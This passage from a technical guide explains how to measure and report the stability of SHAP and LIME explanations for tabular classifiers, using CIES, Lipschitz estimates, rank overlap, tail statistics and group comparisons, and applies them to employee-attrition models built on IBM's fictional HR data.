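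*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tries to reduce disagreement between explanation methods by making their agreement a goal of training, alongside accuracy. Developers can choose how much disagreement to accept. A model trained this way may well be easier to explain, but because it was selected for agreement, agreement between two methods is no longer independent evidence that either is right. An auditor still has to test whether the explanations are faithful.

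## Scoring how far an explanation moves

Once an auditor has explained a record and its altered copies, two steps turn the results into a single number for how far the explanation moved:

1. Measure the distance between the original attributions and those of each copy.
2. Combine the distances and divide by a reference size. A movement of 0.1 is large if the attributions are around 0.05 and small if they are around 2.

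Most of the published scores differ in these two steps, but the choice of alterations can change the result just as much.

### How CIES works

Văduva and colleagues designed the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES) for business records. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean more stable explanations. The scores of 0.0 to 0.89 for the employee records were CIES scores.

To make a copy, the program adds normally distributed noise to each numerical feature. The noise's standard deviation is ε times the feature's value, and the default ε is 0.03, so a salary of 4,000 gets noise with a standard deviation of 120. For a value of zero, which would otherwise get no noise, the standard deviation is ε. Categories such as job title stay as they are. The experiments used 20 copies per person.

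The program then ranks the features by the absolute size of their original attributions. With M features, the feature at rank r gets the weight

w = (1/r) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M)

The weights add up to 1 and favour the top of the list. With 20 features, the first five carry 63.5% of the weight, compared with 25% if all weights were equal. The score follows from three formulas, in which φⱼ is the attribution to feature j, x is the original record and x′ is a copy:

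- Distance to one copy: D = Σ wⱼ × |φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x′)|
- Size of the original explanation: S = Σ wⱼ × |φⱼ(x)|
- CIES = max(0, 1 − average D / S)

A score of 1 means every copy had exactly the same attributions as the original. A score of 0 means the average movement was at least as large as the explanation itself.

### A score worked by hand

Suppose an employee's attributions are 0.30 for length of service, 0.10 for overtime and 0.05 for commuting distance. The reciprocal ranks 1, 1/2 and 1/3 add up to 11/6, so the weights are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. The weighted size is (6 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.05)/11 = 0.20. To keep the arithmetic short, each row below treats a single copy as if it were the only one:

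| Attributions of the copy | Weighted distance | CIES | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.19, 0.21, 0.05) | 0.09 | 0.55 | Changes to overtime |
| (0.41, 0.21, 0.05) | 0.09 | 0.55 | Still length of service |
| (0.30, 0.10, 0.35) | 0.055 | 0.73 | Changes to commuting distance |

The first two copies get the same score, although only one changes the employee's main reason. CIES uses absolute differences, so it doesn't distinguish between two attributions moving towards each other and two rising together.

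The third copy is more worrying because it scores higher than the copy whose main reason stayed the same, even though commuting distance jumps from last place to first. The weights come from the original ranking, in which commuting distance was last. The effect grows with the number of features. In the employee records, which have 31 features, the last-ranked one has a weight of only 0.008.

A score of 0 can also be misleading. If the original attributions were a tenth as large, at 0.030, 0.010 and 0.005, the weighted size would be 0.020. The same absolute movement of 0.09 would be four and a half times that size, and the score would be 0. SHAP attributions add up to the gap between a person's prediction and the average one, so they are often small for people whose prediction is close to the average. For them, a 0 may only mean that the original attributions were small. If all the attributions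 are zero, the formula divides by zero and gives no score. An auditor should therefore list the weighted size next to each score.

Averaging over the copies can hide rare changes. If the explanation moves to (0.19, 0.21, 0.05) for one copy in 20 and stays the same for the other 19, CIES is 0.98, although one plausible error in 20 would change the main reason. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) therefore recommends looking at the largest change as well as the average, particularly when the stakes are high.

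Văduva and colleagues argue that rank weights help CIES discriminate better than equal weights would. The two versions gave significantly different scores in all 24 combinations of dataset, model and training method they tested, but this shows only that the two formulas give different numbers. The average scores of the four kinds of model were further apart with equal weights (0.766 to 0.899) than with rank weights (0.848 to 0.927), and both versions put the models in the same order. The better argument for rank weights is that people read the top of the list.

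### Matching the noise to real errors

Ben's case shows how strongly a score depends on the noise. His attributions are 0.5 for length of service and 0.3 for overtime, but they change to 0 and 0.6 once his service reaches two years. With two features the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the weighted change is as large as the original explanation. His CIES is therefore 1 minus the share of noisy copies in which his service reaches two years.

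A standard deviation of 3% of 1.9 years is about three weeks. About 4% of the copies would then reach two years, and Ben's score would be around 0.96. If dates in the personnel system are typically three months off, a standard deviation of three months is more realistic. About 34% of the copies would then reach two years, for a score of 0.66. If the system rounds to whole years, every copy has two years and the score is 0.

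Scaling makes the noise harder to interpret. The published CIES algorithm scales the data first and adds the noise afterwards. Văduva and colleagues don't name their scaler, but a common type subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Three per cent of a value scaled this way is 3% of the person's distance from the average. Suppose the average length of service is 7 years, with a standard deviation of 6:

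| Length of service | Noise added before scaling | Noise added after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 years | 21 days | 56 days |
| 7.0 years | 77 days | 66 days |
| 7.1 years | 78 days | 1 day |
| 25 years | 274 days | 197 days |

Someone with 7.1 years' service gets one day of noise, while someone with exactly 7 years gets 66 days because the special rule for zeros applies. No personnel system makes errors in this pattern. People close to the average on most features would get copies almost identical to their own records, so their high scores would be weak evidence about their explanations.

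Proportional noise also works poorly for counts, even without scaling. Văduva and colleagues mention credit-inquiry counts that lag by one entry, but 3% noise changes a count of 2 to something like 2.06 or 1.95. A tree that splits between 2 and 3 inquiries would treat both values as 2, so the audit would almost never test the off-by-one error that occurs in practice.

It is better to start from the errors themselves, add them to the raw record and then scale as usual. An auditor can often estimate them by comparing two sources for the same fact, such as payroll and personnel files, or by looking at past corrections. For example:

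| Feature | Known error | How to alter the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | The form rounds to the nearest 100 | Any amount up to 50 above or below |
| Credit inquiries | The newest entry is sometimes missing | Add one inquiry, but never remove one |
| Length of service | Start dates are up to three months off | Move the start date and recalculate everything that depends on it |
| Job category | Clerks confuse two codes in 2% of files | Swap those two codes |

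Rare errors need a separate test. If 2% of files contain a wrong code, and each of 20 copies has the same 2% chance of containing one, all 20 will be free of it about two times in three. Deliberately putting the wrong code in one copy tests its effect directly.

### Categories and impossible records

CIES leaves categorical features unchanged, and these can make up much of a record. In the German Credit data, 13 of the 20 features are categorical, which may partly explain the high scores on that dataset.

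The opposite extreme is to replace each category with a random draw from all its values. *Assessing Robustness of Machine Learning Models using Covariate Perturbations* (2024) compares this with a gentler method on credit-card data from Taiwan. The gentler method is more likely to swap categories with similar average outcomes. The averages were 0.197 for customers who had been to graduate school, 0.235 for university and 0.256 for high school, so the method would be more likely to change "graduate school" to "university" than to "high school". The paper also limits how many altered copies of a record it accepts, which is useful for yes-or-no features, where the only possible change is to the opposite value. But clerks don't necessarily confuse categories with similar outcomes, so an organisation that knows which codes get mixed up should use those instead.

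Many programs store a category as a row of columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Adding noise to these columns creates records that make no sense, such as a person who lives 0.4 in one state and 0.7 in another. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) applied an attack method designed for images, which searches for input changes that fool a classifier, to 1,000 records with a column for each state. Values in the state columns reached 247,739. A version of the attack constrained to keep the format produced valid records and took little extra time.

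Other combinations break business rules. A borrower can't have more open credit accounts than total accounts, for example, and *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) includes this rule in its search as a formal constraint. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) points out that even a tiny change to a record is implausible if it violates such a rule. An auditor can list the rules, recalculate totals and ratios after each change, and discard any copy that still violates one. These checks apply only to the copies, so SHAP may still combine values in impossible ways while explaining them.

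*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) keeps copies realistic by grouping similar records into clusters, taking a central record from each, and altering a person's values using a central record from a neighbouring cluster. It then drops every copy for which the model's prediction changes. This makes sense when testing an explainer, since a different prediction needs different reasons, but in an audit it removes the copies that matter most to someone close to the cut-off. An audit can keep this information by reporting the share of copies with a changed prediction and scoring the rest separately.

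### Dividing by the change in the input or the output

CIES divides the movement by the size of the explanation. An older measure divides it by the size of the change in the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, called it the local Lipschitz estimate:

L(x) = max over nearby x′ of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The double bars stand for Euclidean distance. The result is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, so lower values are better here. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the worst copy rather than relying on random ones, with a limit of 40 explanations per person for LIME and SHAP. For categorical records, they compared each person with similar people in the test data. This guarantees realistic records, but the neighbours are different people, and someone unusual may have none.

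Ben's attributions move by √(0.5² + 0.3²) = 0.58 when his service rises by 0.1 years, and dividing the first number by the second gives a ratio of 5.8. A colleague with 1.99 years' service and the same attributions would have a ratio of 58, because the colleague is only 0.01 years from the same step. If service were measured in months, Ben's ratio would be 0.49. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warn that no single value is ideal and use the measure only for comparisons. The measure works best for comparing explainers on the same model, with all features on a common scale.

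Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, raise a more basic objection. The Lipschitz estimate assumes that the model behaves similarly for similar inputs. If the model's behaviour changes, a faithful explanation has to change too, and the estimate counts this as instability. They propose three alternatives, all of which use the percentage change in each attribution and take the worst copy with the same predicted class:

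- Relative input stability divides by the percentage change in the input.
- Relative representation stability divides by the percentage change in the values inside a neural network, which requires access to the network.
- Relative output stability divides by the change in the model's raw score, usually in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p.

Despite the names, higher values mean less stable explanations. Ben's attributions change by −100% and +100%, a combined distance of 1.41. His predicted probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7, a change of 1.35 in log-odds, so his relative output stability is about 1.05. If a noisy explainer had changed the attributions this much while the prediction stayed the same, the formula would divide by a tiny constant and give a very large value. The measure is therefore good at finding explanations that move more than the prediction. It can still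 wrongly flag an explanation as unstable when the model reaches the same score in a different way.

If changes in attributions are measured as percentages, trivial features can dominate the result. An attribution that rises from 0.001 to 0.003 has changed by 200%, while a main reason whose attribution falls from 0.30 to 0.15 has changed by only 50%. The percentage is also undefined when the starting attribution is zero.

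### Why CIES and the Lipschitz estimate disagree

Văduva and colleagues also calculated Lipschitz ratios for their models. They converted each ratio L into 1/(1 + L), so that 1 means perfectly stable, as it does for CIES. The averages over all their datasets were:

| Model | CIES | CIES with equal weights | Lipschitz, worst copy | Lipschitz, average copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.927 | 0.899 | 0.839 | 0.921 |
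| CatBoost | 0.924 | 0.892 | 0.307 | 0.494 |
| LightGBM | 0.863 | 0.803 | 0.144 | 0.280 |
| XGBoost | 0.848 | 0.766 | 0.159 | 0.291 |

CatBoost is almost as stable as the random forest by CIES, but far less stable by the Lipschitz score (0.307 against 0.839). Văduva and colleagues explain the difference by one or two unimportant features with volatile attributions, which can dominate the Lipschitz ratio but have little weight in CIES. A manager who reads only the top three to five reasons would never see those features.

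This can't be the main cause, because CatBoost still scores 0.892 when all features have equal weight. Its attributions, including the unimportant ones, moved by only about 11% of their total size on average. Using the average copy instead of the worst one raises CatBoost's Lipschitz score from 0.307 to 0.494, so scoring by the worst copy explains more of the gap than the ranks do.

Much of the rest may come from the units. According to SHAP's documentation, its tree explainer by default divides up probabilities for scikit-learn's random forests, but log-odds for XGBoost and LightGBM. CatBoost also adds up its trees in log-odds. A small change in probability is at least four times as large in log-odds, and about eleven times as large when the probability is 0.1. The choice of units affects the Lipschitz ratio, because only the numerator changes, but not CIES, where the explanation's movement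 and size are in the same units. The random forest's score of 0.839 corresponds to a ratio of 0.19, and eleven times that ratio would give a score of 0.32, close to CatBoost's.

Văduva and colleagues don't state which output they explained, so the units are a likely but unproven cause. Explaining all four models in probabilities, which SHAP allows if the user supplies background data, would settle the question. Until then, the low Lipschitz scores aren't good evidence that boosted trees have less stable explanations than random forests.

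### Comparing the order of the reasons

People usually receive reasons as a short list. Unlike the scores so far, top-k Jaccard overlap directly measures whether that list changes. It is the number of features two lists share divided by the number of distinct features across both, and Balfaqih and Arief used it for their top-five lists. With three reasons per list, the overlap can only be 1, 0.5, 0.2 or 0, and replacing one reason lowers it from 1 to 0.5. The order of the reasons does not affect the score.

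Rank-biased overlap (RBO), which researchers developed for comparing search results, takes the order into account. It first calculates the share of features that two rankings have in common at each depth: A₁ for the first place, A₂ for the first two places, and so on. It then averages these shares with weights that shrink by a factor p at each step. For two complete rankings of d features, Hwang and colleagues use

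RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + … + pᵈ⁻¹A_d) + pᵈ

with p = 1 − 1/d. In the three-feature example p is 2/3. Swapping the first two features gives 0.67, while swapping the last two gives 0.89. But with ten features p is 0.9, and swapping the first two still gives 0.90. An auditor who cares about the main reason should choose a smaller p. With p = 0.5, the same swap gives 0.50.

Tree models often give several features an attribution of exactly zero, which creates ties in the rankings. If the program always lists tied features in column order, they appear in the same order in both rankings and inflate the score. In *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, Corsi and Urbano (2024) found this inflation in real search results and warned that breaking ties at random adds noise instead. One of their formulas avoids both problems by averaging over every possible order of the tied items.

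Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how many places in the ranking can be trusted. They run the explainer 50 times on the same record and estimate the spread of each feature's attribution. If the spreads of two features overlap too much, their order is uncertain. The explanation's k-stability is the length of the longest run of clearly separated features, counting from the top of the ranking. This is a practical way to decide how many reasons to show when the explainer relies on sampling. It is uninformative for an exact explainer, because every run gives the same attributions and even features with trivially different attributions look perfectly separated.

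### Pairing a magnitude score with a main-reason check

The choice of score depends on the decision the auditor has to make:

| Decision | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Can we quote the size of each contribution? | CIES, with the weighted size |
| Could one realistic error change the explanation drastically? | The largest distance over all copies |
| Which explainer is steadier on this model? | Lipschitz estimate |
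| Does the explanation change more than the prediction? | Relative output stability |
| Will the person get the same set of reasons? | Top-k Jaccard, with k set to the number of reasons given |
| Does a longer ranking keep its order? | RBO with a deliberately chosen p |
| How many reasons can we show in order? | k-stability, for explainers that sample |

For a general audit, two numbers per person are usually enough: CIES or a similar magnitude score, and the share of copies with a different main reason. The second should also account for whether the main reason raises or lowers the risk. Krishna and colleagues define signed rank agreement, which counts a feature as matching only if it has the same rank and sign in both explanations. Applied only to the top-ranked feature, this measure also detects when long service stays the main reason but switches from lowering the risk to raising it.

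CIES and the main-reason check compensate for each other's weaknesses. In the worked example, the copies with a score of 0.55 look identical by CIES, but they have different results on the main-reason check. The check exaggerates small changes when two reasons are almost equal. If overtime contributes 0.101 and length of service 0.100, very slight noise reverses their order, while CIES stays at about 0.99. The employee's explanation has barely changed, so it is sensible to present both reasons as equally important.

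As with reruns of the explainer, using too few copies can miss a rare change. If 5% of realistic errors change the main reason, there is about a 36% chance that none of 20 copies will show it. A fast explainer makes more copies practical. Văduva and colleagues needed 0.01 to 0.10 seconds per person with SHAP's exact tree algorithm, so 200 copies should take about 2 to 20 seconds.

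## Reading the whole distribution: boxplots, percentiles and the worst cases

The simplest way for an auditor to summarize everyone's stability scores is to average them, but an average can hide very unstable explanations. Suppose 95 people have a score of 0.95 and the other five have a score of 0. The average is about 0.90, the same as if all 100 people had scored 0.90. The median, or middle score, is even less helpful. It is 0.95 in the first case and 0.90 in the second, so the model with five very unstable explanations looks better.

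A boxplot shows more of the distribution, and Văduva and colleagues used boxplots for the scores in their employee records. But a boxplot can hide people with very low scores.

### Building a boxplot

NIST's *What are outliers in the data?*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the usual recipe. Take the stability scores of 19 people, from lowest to highest:

0.08, 0.62, 0.79, 0.84, 0.86, 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99

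1. Find the quartiles. The lower quartile is the score at position 0.25 × (n + 1), here the fifth, which is 0.86. The median is the tenth score, 0.92, and the upper quartile is the fifteenth, 0.96.
2. Draw a box from the lower to the upper quartile, with a line at the median. The box covers the middle half of the people.
3. Subtract the lower quartile from the upper one. The result, 0.10, is the interquartile range.
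4. Calculate the lower fences. The inner fence is 1.5 interquartile ranges below the box, at 0.71, and the outer fence is 3 ranges below it, at 0.56. The upper fences are above 1, so no score can reach them.
5. Draw a line, or whisker, from each end of the box to the furthest score inside the inner fence. These scores are 0.79 and 0.99.
6. Draw a dot for every score beyond the whiskers. The 0.62 is a mild outlier because it falls between the two lower fences, and the 0.08 is an extreme one.

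Some programs instead extend the whiskers to the lowest and highest scores, or to chosen percentiles, so the caption should give the rule. If the whiskers ran to the extremes, this plot would have a long line from 0.86 down to 0.08, and a reader couldn't tell that only two people scored below 0.79.

NIST advises analysts to find out why an outlier occurred before they consider deleting it. In a stability audit, analysts rarely have a good reason to delete one, because the outliers may be the people with fragile explanations.

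The number of dots on a boxplot is a poor measure of how many people have unstable explanations. The usual fences use a multiplier of 1.5 whatever the sample size, so larger samples tend to produce more dots. For normally distributed data, the expected number of outliers is about 0.4 + 0.007n (R Documentation, *LVboxplot*), or roughly 70 among 10,000 people, even if nothing unusual has happened. In *When Tukey meets Chauvenet*, Lin, Zhang and Tong (2025) propose fences that move outwards as the sample grows, with a multiplier of about 2.5 for 10,000 normally distributed values. This reduces false alarms, but it still only identifies scores that are unusual for that model. If half of a company's employees score 0.3, the fences won't flag them, even though their explanations are unstable.

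### What a boxplot hides

In the example with 95 people at 0.95 and five at 0, both quartiles and the median are 0.95. The box shrinks to a line, and the five people at 0 appear as a single dot. The plot would look the same with one person at 0, or with 24. Spreading the dots sideways or printing a count beside them shows how many people are at 0.

Boxplots also hide clusters. *Methods for Presenting Statistical Information* praises the boxplot for its simplicity, since it shows the centre, spread and symmetry of the data at once. But if half the employees score 0.35 and the other half 0.95, the median is 0.65, a score that nobody has. The employees in each half may well have something in common, such as being on the same side of a split in a decision tree. A histogram would show both clusters. So would a violin plot, which draws a smooth curve of how common each score is, but the smoothing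 can make a handful of zeros almost invisible.

The most serious problem occurs when the box is wide. If the quartiles are 0.50 and 0.90, the lower fence is at −0.10, so even a score of 0 falls inside the whisker. A score of 0 can never appear as an outlier if the lower quartile is below 60% of the upper one. NIST's example of 90 measurements has a lower fence of −39, although the smallest measurement is 30. But if a model's quartiles are 0.94 and 0.98, its plot shows a dot for anyone below 0.88. An auditor who compares the two models by counting dots could easily choose the worse one.

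In *Letter-value plots*, Hofmann, Kafadar and Wickham (2011) developed an alternative to the boxplot for large datasets. It adds boxes for the outer eighths, sixteenths and so on, as long as there is enough data to support them. They warn that details beyond the quartiles may not be trustworthy with fewer than about 200 cases. In a dataset of 10,000 people, even the lowest sixty-fourth contains about 156.

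### Numbers for the lower tail

The lower tail means the people with the worst scores, and there are several ways to summarise it. To see how they differ, imagine three models that each score 1,000 employees:

| | Model A: 40 people at 0, 960 at 0.94 | Model B: 100 people at 0.45, 900 at 0.95 | Model C: one person at 0, 999 at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
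| 1st percentile | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 5th percentile | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Share below 0.5 | 4% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

The minimum is the same for Model A, where 40 people score 0, and Model C, where only one does. It also can't rise as an auditor scores more people, so a thorough audit will tend to report a worse minimum than a careless one. The 5th percentile hides Model A's 40 zeros because they are just under 5% of the staff, so Model A looks best by that measure.

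The share below a cut-off is the easiest to explain, since it converts directly into a number of people. But it depends heavily on the cut-off. Model B has 100 people below 0.5 and none below 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0 also count the same. The mean of the worst 5%, which risk managers call conditional value at risk, reflects how low the scores are, and Model A ranks last on it. However, it doesn't show how many people have a problem.

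A cumulative plot avoids most of these choices. The horizontal axis is the stability score, and the height of the curve is the share of people with that score or lower. Model A's curve starts at 4%, stays flat until 0.94 and then jumps to 100%. Readers can look up any cut-off or percentile. A logarithmic vertical axis helps because 0.1% and 1% would otherwise be too close to the bottom to tell apart.

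For most audits, I would want the number of people below a justified cut-off, the 1st percentile and the cumulative plot.

### How many people to check

A random sample can easily miss rare problems. If a share p of all explanations is fragile, a random sample of n people contains no fragile case with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If 1% of explanations are fragile, an audit of 100 randomly chosen people has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of including none of them.

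The same formula shows what a clean result can rule out. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit with 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n. If none of 100 people has a fragile explanation, the true share could still be about 3%, or 300 people in 10,000. Ruling out smaller shares takes much larger samples:

| Share to rule out | People to check if none is fragile |
|---|---|
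| 3% or more | 99 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.5% or more | 598 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

Finding even one fragile case raises the limit. One in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share of up to 4.7%. The numbers are a little lower if the sample covers much of a fixed population. In a workforce of exactly 10,000, checking about 2,600 people is enough to rule out ten fragile cases, if none of their cases is fragile.

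Percentiles from small samples are also very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for the 5th percentile of 100 scores runs from the second-lowest score to the eleventh-lowest. Suppose the lowest eleven scores are 0.00, 0.12, 0.31, 0.48, 0.62, 0.70, 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.83. The estimate is 0.62, but the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.83, so the problem could be serious or minor. With 1,000 scores, the interval narrows to roughly the 37th- to the 64th-lowest score. The 1st percentile of 100 scores is close to the minimum, and in 37% of samples the true 1st percentile is lower than every score in the sample.

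A narrow confidence interval on the mean doesn't show how individual scores are spread. If 5% of 10,000 people score 0 and the rest score 0.95, the interval runs from about 0.898 to 0.907, and nobody's score falls inside it. Scoring more people would narrow the interval, but one person in twenty would still score 0.

Sampling is often unnecessary. At the speeds Văduva and colleagues measured for tree models, scoring all 10,000 people would take two to 17 minutes. The sampling formulas then matter only for people who aren't in the data yet, such as next year's applicants. They matter much more for slow explainers, which can take several seconds per person.

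### Retesting the lowest scores

A score based on 20 altered copies is an estimate, and the people with the worst scores got them partly through bad luck. Suppose a realistic error changes the main reason 10% of the time for each of 1,000 people. With 20 copies per person, about 11 people will see their main reason change in six copies or more. These 11 would top the list of worst cases with a measured rate of at least 30%, although their true rate is 10%.

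The solution is to retest the lowest scorers with new altered copies, perhaps 200 each, and to use only those copies for the final figure. Including the old copies would keep some of the bad luck that put these people on the list. If the explainer uses random background data, the retest should also draw a new set, because one unusual draw may have lowered the first score.

A fragile explanation can also pass by luck, so an auditor should retest a random sample of the people who passed. If many of them fail the second time, the first round used too few copies for everyone.

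### Choosing a cut-off by its consequences

A useful cut-off for the stability score, which need not be 0.5, marks the point at which the organisation would do something different, such as asking a person to review the case or not giving a main reason.

The share of copies with a different main reason makes it fairly easy to decide when a case needs manual review. Suppose a review costs one unit, and giving someone a main reason that an ordinary data error would have changed does ten units of harm. If the main reason changes in a share q of realistic copies, giving it without a review does 10q units of expected harm, so a review is worthwhile when q is above 10%. If the harm is 50 units, the cut-off falls to 2%. These values are rough judgements, but writing them down lets other people dispute them. The harm is small if a manager raises the wrong topic in a routine conversation with Ben,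 and much larger if an applicant spends a year fixing the wrong problem.

A strict cut-off also needs more copies. Twenty can't measure a share of 2%, because one changed copy is already 5%.

CIES has no such direct meaning, so an auditor has to work out what the scores correspond to. One way is to compare the reasons that a few hundred people from across the range would have received from each altered copy, and look for the score below which the differences become unacceptable. This cut-off is valid only for that model and that kind of noise. Ben's CIES ranged from 0 to 0.96 depending on the noise, so he could pass or fail a cut-off of 0.8.

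Analysts should choose the cut-off before looking at the scores. Otherwise they can too easily place it just below an inconvenient cluster of scores, as a cut-off of 0.4 would do for Model B. Reporting the shares at slightly higher and lower cut-offs makes such a choice visible.

### Sampling where the reasons matter

A simple random sample mostly contains typical people, who may not be the ones an auditor needs to worry about. If a classifier predicts that 5% of employees will leave, a random sample of 100 includes only about five of them, even though theirs are the reasons managers will read. The auditor can instead use stratified sampling, which divides people into groups, or strata, and samples enough from each.

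Predicted class is one sensible way to divide them. Another is nearness to the decision threshold, since a small data error there can change the prediction as well as the reasons. Here is an invented example with 10,000 employees:

| Stratum | People | Sampled | Fragile cases found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to stay, far from the threshold | 8,300 | 300 | 1 | 28 |
| Predicted to leave, far from the threshold | 1,200 | 300 | 6 | 24 |
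| Near the threshold | 500 | 300 | 45 | 75 |

The auditor found 52 fragile cases among the 900 people sampled, or 5.8%, but this isn't the rate for the whole workforce because the sample heavily overrepresents people near the threshold. Multiplying each stratum's rate by its size and adding the results gives an estimate of 127 people, or 1.3%. Much of the uncertainty comes from the largest stratum, where one fragile case in a sample of 300 is compatible with as many as 130 among all 8,300 people.

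Checking only the people near the decision threshold would miss cases like Ben's. His score was well above the threshold, but his explanation was fragile because he was close to the step at two years' service.

### Differences between groups

Fragile explanations may be more common for women, older people or ethnic minorities, and an overall figure won't show this. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites healthcare research from 2020 in which SHAP and LIME explanations were less stable and less faithful for minority patients.

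In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) compared the quality of explanations across groups defined by sex or race, using German Credit, COMPAS and a set of student records. They explained logistic regressions and neural networks with six methods, and measured stability by adding noise to each record five times. They found significant differences between groups in 30 of 162 combinations of dataset, model, method and quality measure. For stability alone, they found significant differences in 5 of 36 combinations, four of them on COMPAS.

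The result for stability is weaker than it looks. Dai and colleagues repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data and compared one group's five averages with the other's. With so few values, the test they used can't produce a p-value below 0.008. Chance alone would make about one of the 36 comparisons significant, so the five found are more than expected, but none could remain significant after a strict correction for 36 tests. Comparing averages can also hide the worst cases, since two groups can both average 0.90 even if only one contains people who score 0.

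Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, instead studied faithfulness, or how often the simple model behind an explanation made the same prediction as the classifier. For a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, LIME's agreement for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. For a logistic regression on the same data, the gap was 2.0 points. The worst-served group wasn't always the minority.

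SHAP showed no gaps in faithfulness when it used every feature, because its attributions add up to the classifier's output by construction. This result therefore isn't evidence that its explanations are equally good for everyone. Gaps appeared once Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanations to fewer features, which is how people usually see them. They also simulated an admissions officer who relied on such explanations, and larger gaps in faithfulness led to larger gaps in the accuracy of the decisions. The simulation's assumptions about human behaviour came from a different task, so it illustrates a possible harm but doesn't establish how large that harm is.

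Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) later looked for the causes in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* by simulating data in which they controlled the differences between two groups. The gap in LIME's faithfulness reached 27.6 percentage points when a feature had a different relationship with the outcome in each group, but stayed below 2 points when one group was merely scarce in the training data. Collecting more records from a small group may therefore do little to narrow the gap if the model is missing a real difference between the groups.

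The explanation method may also contribute. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested six explanation methods on five language models, using pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words. All six methods could show significant gender gaps, including in stability, even when the models were trained only on balanced data. Because these were text models, the results can't be used to estimate the size of the gaps for employee or credit records.

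*GESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) compares two groups' stability with a single number, the difference between their average stability scores. On German Credit, this difference ranged from 0.01 to 0.05 across four training methods, based on 100 sampled cases. If the scores within each group had a standard deviation of 0.1, comparing 50 people with 50 others would give a standard error of 0.02, so some of these differences could easily be noise.

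*MESD* (2026), by the same researchers, goes further by comparing groups defined by combinations of traits, such as race and sex. A model's explanations can be stable on average for women and for Black people, but not for Black women. In a set of recidivism records, a standard neural network's explanations had an average stability of 0.73 for one of four such groups and 0.85 to 0.88 for the others. The measure gives the most weight to the worst-off groups, but each group's score is an average, so it can miss a few very fragile cases within a group.

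Any such measure is noisy for small groups. *MESD* pulls a small group's average towards the average for everyone with the same outcome, giving the group's own score a weight of n/(n + λ), where n is the group's size. With n = 20, λ = 20, a group average of 0.65 and an overall average of 0.75, the adjusted score is 0.70. This reduces noise but would shrink a real disadvantage by just as much, so an auditor should also report the unadjusted score and the group's size.

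Checking the predictions for fairness doesn't replace any of this. In *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026), differences in error rates between groups accounted for only about 6% of the variation in differences between their explanations. Hiding sex or race from the explainer may not be enough either. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined explanations written by language models. Withholding these attributes mostly removed differences in tone and in the features mentioned, but some groups still received less faithful explanations because of their other feature values.

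For an audit, the most direct comparison is the share of people below the cut-off in each group, among people with the same predicted class. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, an auditor needs about 370 people from each group if the shares are 2% and 6%, and about 2,300 if they are 1% and 2%. Many employers don't have that many people in a group, and then it is better to score everyone in the group and report the actual counts.

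## A worked audit: predicting which employees will leave

Employers can already buy software that predicts who will resign. The vendor Arena lists products called "Retention Prediction" and "Flight Risk", and also offers to predict which job applicants will stay longer. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Award-winning AI model is revealing why healthcare workers leave their jobs* that a tool for predicting resignations in Britain's National Health Service had won a major AI prize. A risk score alone doesn't tell a manager what to do, so the reasons that come with it matter a great deal.

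In the study that introduced CIES, Văduva and colleagues tested how stable such reasons are by varying only the input. Their study can serve as a worked example of an audit, and it contains some of the mistakes an auditor should avoid.

### The records and the procedure

The study used a public file of 1,470 employee records from IBM. According to a dataset card on Hugging Face, 237 of the employees left and 1,233 stayed. The features include pay, job role, overtime and satisfaction scores.

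The employees in this dataset are fictional. Baselight's *IBM HR Analytics Employee Attrition & Performance*, a copy of the download page that the study cites, describes the file as "a fictional data set created by IBM data scientists". The tidymodels documentation page *Job attrition* quotes the same sentence from IBM's website.

An audit of invented records can still show that an accurate classifier may give fragile reasons, because that is a fact about the classifier, but not how common the problem is in a real workforce. The auditor also has to guess the size of the noise, because there are no past personnel errors to look up, and can't ask the leavers why they left.

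The procedure for the employee records was:

1. Split the records into 1,176 for training and 294 for testing, with the same share of leavers in each.
2. Train a random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost on the training records. Then train all four again after oversampling with SMOTE, which gives eight models.
3. Draw 100 of the test employees at random for each model.
4. Compute each person's CIES score from the SHAP values of 20 altered copies, using the default noise of 3%.

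### What SMOTE does

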